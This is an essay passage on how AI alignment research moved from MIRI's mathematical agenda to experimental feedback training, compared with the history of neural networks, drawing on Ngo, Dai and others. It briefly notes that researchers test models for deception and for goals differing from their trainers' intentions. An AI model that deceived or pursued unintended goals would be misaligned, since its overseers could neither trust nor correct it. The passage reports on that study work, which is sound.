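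Ngo also thinks the community failed to challenge these arguments because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes an earlier post in which he wrote that they had traded clarity about AGI for "conformity to the ML ontology," meaning machine learning's own way of dividing up the subject. By his account, "alignment research" came to include much of what a company would do anyway to improve its products.

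Ngo knew many of these people and worked at two of the companies. He admits he voted down a post criticising the community's silence about the companies, because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. This admission makes his description of the atmosphere more believable. His claims about other people's motives are harder to check, and he has a stake in the question, since he now favours agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. He thinks Christiano overlooked that possibility by treating prosaic alignment as the opposite of trying to understand intelligence.

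Wei Dai, who had criticised MIRI's strategy when most of LessWrong supported it, replied that Ngo was too kind to the founders. Dai pointed out that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher, and argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that plan. In Dai's view, the underlying problem is that people in general, including those at MIRI, are bad at strategy and philosophy.

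Dai's evidence for MIRI's intentions in 2016 is partly indirect. It consists of a plan from about 2013, the lack of a clear retraction, and what a former employee told him about later recruiting. Ngo doubted that the plan was still in force. He also argued that it would have failed gracefully, because MIRI meant to solve the theory before building anything.

If Ngo is right, the founders had a sounder agenda and lost control of it to newer people with other incentives. If Dai is right, the confidence that led people to join or start AI companies was there from the beginning, and the change of method made it harder to see that this confidence had persisted. But Dai attributes the fault to humans in general, so other founders would probably have shared it, in which case it isn't a founder effect.

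### The view that the new methods worked better

A simpler explanation is that language models made experiments possible. In its first paper, Anthropic said that alignment researchers once had a good excuse for working on theory or narrow systems, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation."

These models also differed from what the founders had expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that it had not been clear how anyone would teach an AI human values. Developers then found that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing learns a good deal about those values on its own. The field had prepared for systems without this knowledge, so it had reason to reconsider its methods.

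Feedback training worked surprisingly well. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, recalled of Sparrow, "I thought it wouldn’t work because just using RL seemed too easy." Ngo himself accepts that events have borne out Christiano's predictions about prosaic AGI and a gradual takeoff.

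Raters' preferences show that a model is useful and pleasant to talk to, but the founders were worried about systems too capable for people to supervise. Christiano and others had defended feedback training as a first step towards scalable oversight. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never happened. The new methods caught on because they were useful on existing systems, which is weaker evidence that they will solve the original problem.

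Agent foundations has produced fewer results. In the discussion of Ngo's posts, one contributor to the theory, who is credited in a well-known paper with its main result, wrote that the theory had little connection to the AI that companies are now developing. Others replied that hardly anyone had seriously tried to find a simple theory of intelligence. Both could be true. With so few people working on it, slow progress doesn't tell us much about whether such a theory exists, and Rosenblatt's supporters could have made the same argument about neural networks in 1970.

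### Which founding ideas survived

Concern about an AI catastrophe outlasted the mathematical approach of MIRI, which gave up most of that work but continued to give its warning. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists what the leaders of five large AI companies have publicly said about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Their estimates range from about zero to 25%.

This concern reached DeepMind through Shane Legg, who took part in LessWrong early on and gave talks about the danger of AGI before he co-founded the company. He later set up a technical safety team there. According to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind then attracted people interested in alignment by offering more money, time and prestige than universities could.

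This looks more like a founder effect than the mathematics does, but the idea had other sources. I. J. Good, who joined the Ratio Club in 1950, wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines and cause an "intelligence explosion." Somebody would probably have taken up the subject once AI began to improve quickly, so the founders' main contribution may have been to have a community ready by then.

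Some of their concepts survived too. Researchers test models for deception, or for goals that differ from those their trainers intended, and one participant in the discussion traced these ideas mainly to theoretical work. The habit of dividing research into alignment and capabilities (making AI more powerful) also survived, although Ngo now thinks the distinction has lost most of its meaning.

One of the founders' omissions has been partly corrected. The early community had paid little attention to bias and other present harms, but companies selling chatbots could not ignore them. Anthropic's work on finding harmful outputs covered social bias, offensive language and extremist text. Ngo objects that this is ideological control presented as safety. Commercial pressure brought these subjects into the companies' safety work, with little contribution from AI ethics conferences or the Alignment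 Forum. The safety teams remain small, at under 5% of employees at all five companies by Arb Research's estimate.

### Why one reversal took so much longer

| | Neural networks | Experimental alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About 45 years, from the mid-1960s to 2012 | Under 10 years, from 2016 |
| Who brought the new approach | Researchers who had worked outside AI's main laboratories | Existing members, and newcomers trained in machine learning |
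| Money | Modest until 2012 | A large philanthropic funder and AI companies, almost from the start |
| Decisive result | ImageNet contest, 2012 | None on supervising AI more capable than people |

The new alignment researchers got funding without needing a decisive result first. Open Philanthropy began its AI programme just as the arguments were changing, and its staff did not share all of MIRI's views. In the discussion of Ngo's posts, one participant argued that dependence on a single funder mattered less than how much that funder disagreed with the field's founders. If so, gatekeeping continued, and the founders lost influence largely because someone else gained the power to choose which research to fund.

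Neural-network researchers had no such patron, and they needed better evidence. They got it from a public contest that their opponents could also enter. Winning this way took longer, but it made their victory easier to defend. Nobody can run a similar contest for the problem that alignment's founders cared about most, because the systems it concerns don't exist yet or are too dangerous to test freely.

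The type of work also affected how quickly each field moved away from its founding agenda. A researcher at an AI company could try feedback training in weeks, while Widrow's successors waited for a training rule, then for data, then for suitable chips.

The rise of neural networks contributed to the shift in alignment research. Alignment researchers could experiment on trained models only because neural networks had succeeded after 2012. MIRI's founders had chosen their agenda when nobody knew what kind of AI would work, and the networks that displaced symbolic AI also made general mathematics look less urgent. With different founders, alignment research would probably have moved towards experiments at about the same time, though perhaps without the same emphasis on catastrophe.

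### The also-rans

Both stories concern approaches that became famous. In his review of the sociologists' essays, McCarthy complained about a chart that assigned a dominant approach to each period of AI's history. He suggested that someone classify and count PhD theses and the papers from the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence.

Conference papers would show only what reviewers accepted, so a method they always rejected would seem never to have existed. A study of these papers would also exclude neural-network research published in psychology or physics. Theses are better evidence because they include work by people who soon left the field. A historian could follow each thesis author to see who changed methods, who moved to another discipline and who stopped doing research.

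Without such a count, people can easily judge the gatekeepers unfairly. Suppose a founding group rejects twenty methods, of which nineteen are useless and one succeeds forty years later. Historians will write about the one that succeeded, so the group will look like poor judges even though it was right 95% of the time.

Alignment research has also had unsuccessful projects. Ngo recalls that a DeepMind team spent some time on Gaia, a huge virtual world meant to reproduce parts of evolution by having AI agents hunt and eat one another. As far as he knows, nothing came of it. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* says the field has no common knowledge of which projects people have abandoned, why they abandoned them, or which projects have continued under a new name.

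McCarthy also recommended looking at old grant proposals, referees' reports and funders' internal memos. In the United States, the public can sometimes obtain these from government agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Future historians of alignment will find many failed ideas on the field's public forums. But the Act does not cover private foundations or companies, so historians may never see most of the proposals that funders turned down.
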